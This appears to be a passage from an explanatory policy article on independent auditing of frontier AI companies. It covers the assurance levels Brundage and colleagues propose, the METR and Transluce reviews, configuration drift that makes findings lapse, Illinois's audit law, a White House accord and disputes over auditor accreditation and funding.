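| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the company's systems, hardware and decisions, and actively look for deception | Almost nothing that would change the verdict |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, partly because they require technology that doesn't exist. AAL-3, for example, requires computing records with cryptographic proof of where they came from.

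What an auditor could conclude about a claim such as "the training data is representative" depends on the level. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have the developer's description of the training process. At AAL-2, the auditor would see subsets of the data, but these would be good evidence only if the auditor chose them at random. An AAL-2 auditor would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited model and the model customers use, to try to confirm that they are the same.

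METR's work at Anthropic had much of what AAL-2 requires, including months of access, internal data and interviews, but it concentrated on one risk. Transluce's pilot is closer to AAL-1, although Transluce will see some records that belong to AAL-2. Neither could rule out a determined attempt to deceive the reviewers.

An auditor with more access can still make the "abstraction errors" that Brundage and colleagues warn against, examining one part of a company correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one. Or it may protect its public service well but store the underlying model so carelessly that a thief could steal it and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. But a wider audit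 requires more judgement, so two auditors may find it harder to agree.

### Agreement between auditors, and findings that lapse

To improve agreement, Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process, a standard report structure and, where feasible, automated procedures that others can reproduce. At AAL-2, auditors would also rerun some of the company's tests to confirm that it had run them as described. Auditors could still choose their methods and widen the scope when they find a problem.

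These aims conflict to some extent. An auditor who has to follow a standard process may miss an unexpected risk, but auditors who design their own investigations may reach different verdicts. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from analysing one set of scores in different ways, and auditors could also disagree about interviews and other records. Auditors could reduce the conflict by running a fixed set of tests first and reporting their own investigations separately. The agreement statistics used for the EU AI Act reviewers would then apply to the fixed tests. The executive summary of *Frontier AI Auditing* does not set a minimum level of agreement between auditors.

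Agreement is also of little use if the system has changed since the audit. Even when the model itself is the same, its behaviour can change because it also depends on filters, instructions, available tools and other settings. The proposal calls changes in these settings "configuration drift", which is different from the drift in patients or outcomes that hospitals monitor. Such changes could make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

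Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. For example, an auditor might find that a model with a particular filter refused 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests. That finding would lapse if the company replaced the model, relaxed the filter or gave the model internet access. Automated checks would track settings that change quickly, and auditors would periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as safety culture. A new release or serious incident would also prompt a new review.

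Someone has to decide which changes are important enough to cancel an audit finding. If every small adjustment did, companies that update their software daily would never have a valid audit. If only a new model did, a finding would still stand after a company removed a crucial filter.

METR published its review of the August report, for example, on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months. During that time, METR also published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The finding that risk was low in July may still be correct, but it is weak evidence about the models Anthropic had in November.

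### Illinois and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite these reviewers, but Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit can check whether a company followed its safety procedures over the year, but a finding about a particular model could be out of date long before the next audit.

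The federal government has relied on promises. In September, six companies signed a White House accord in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to do the following:

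| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Hire an external auditor | Have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the internal standards the auditor might check. The auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, but it would then be judging the company against rules it had helped write.

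### Disputes over accreditation, payment and standards

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which regulates financial auditors in the US. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Accreditation would help customers and regulators who can't judge an auditor's competence themselves. But the trial in Gujarat showed that certified auditors may still misreport when clients choose and pay them, so accreditation would need to come with checks on auditors' work. Accreditation could also slow the growth of a field with few qualified auditors if the entry requirements favoured large firms.

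METR and Transluce avoid payment from the companies, but donations may not be enough to fund audits of the whole industry. METR's fundraising has gone well so far, and in August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months. Brundage and colleagues envisage both commercial and nonprofit auditors and call for urgent work on forms of payment that make auditors less dependent on their clients. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for favourable terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

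These proposals also come from people with interests of their own. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organizations could gain from more demand for audits. This is no reason to dismiss the proposals, but regulators should also hear from people who don't expect to do the auditing.

Companies and auditors may also disagree about who sets the standards. OpenAI has published four areas it wants assessors to test and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication can be sensible because revealing an unfixed weakness might help attackers. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate those a company has chosen. Otherwise a company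 could steer auditors towards questions it expects to answer well.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such a standard helps readers compare how free two reviewers were, but readers can't use it to tell whether the two would reach the same verdict. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.
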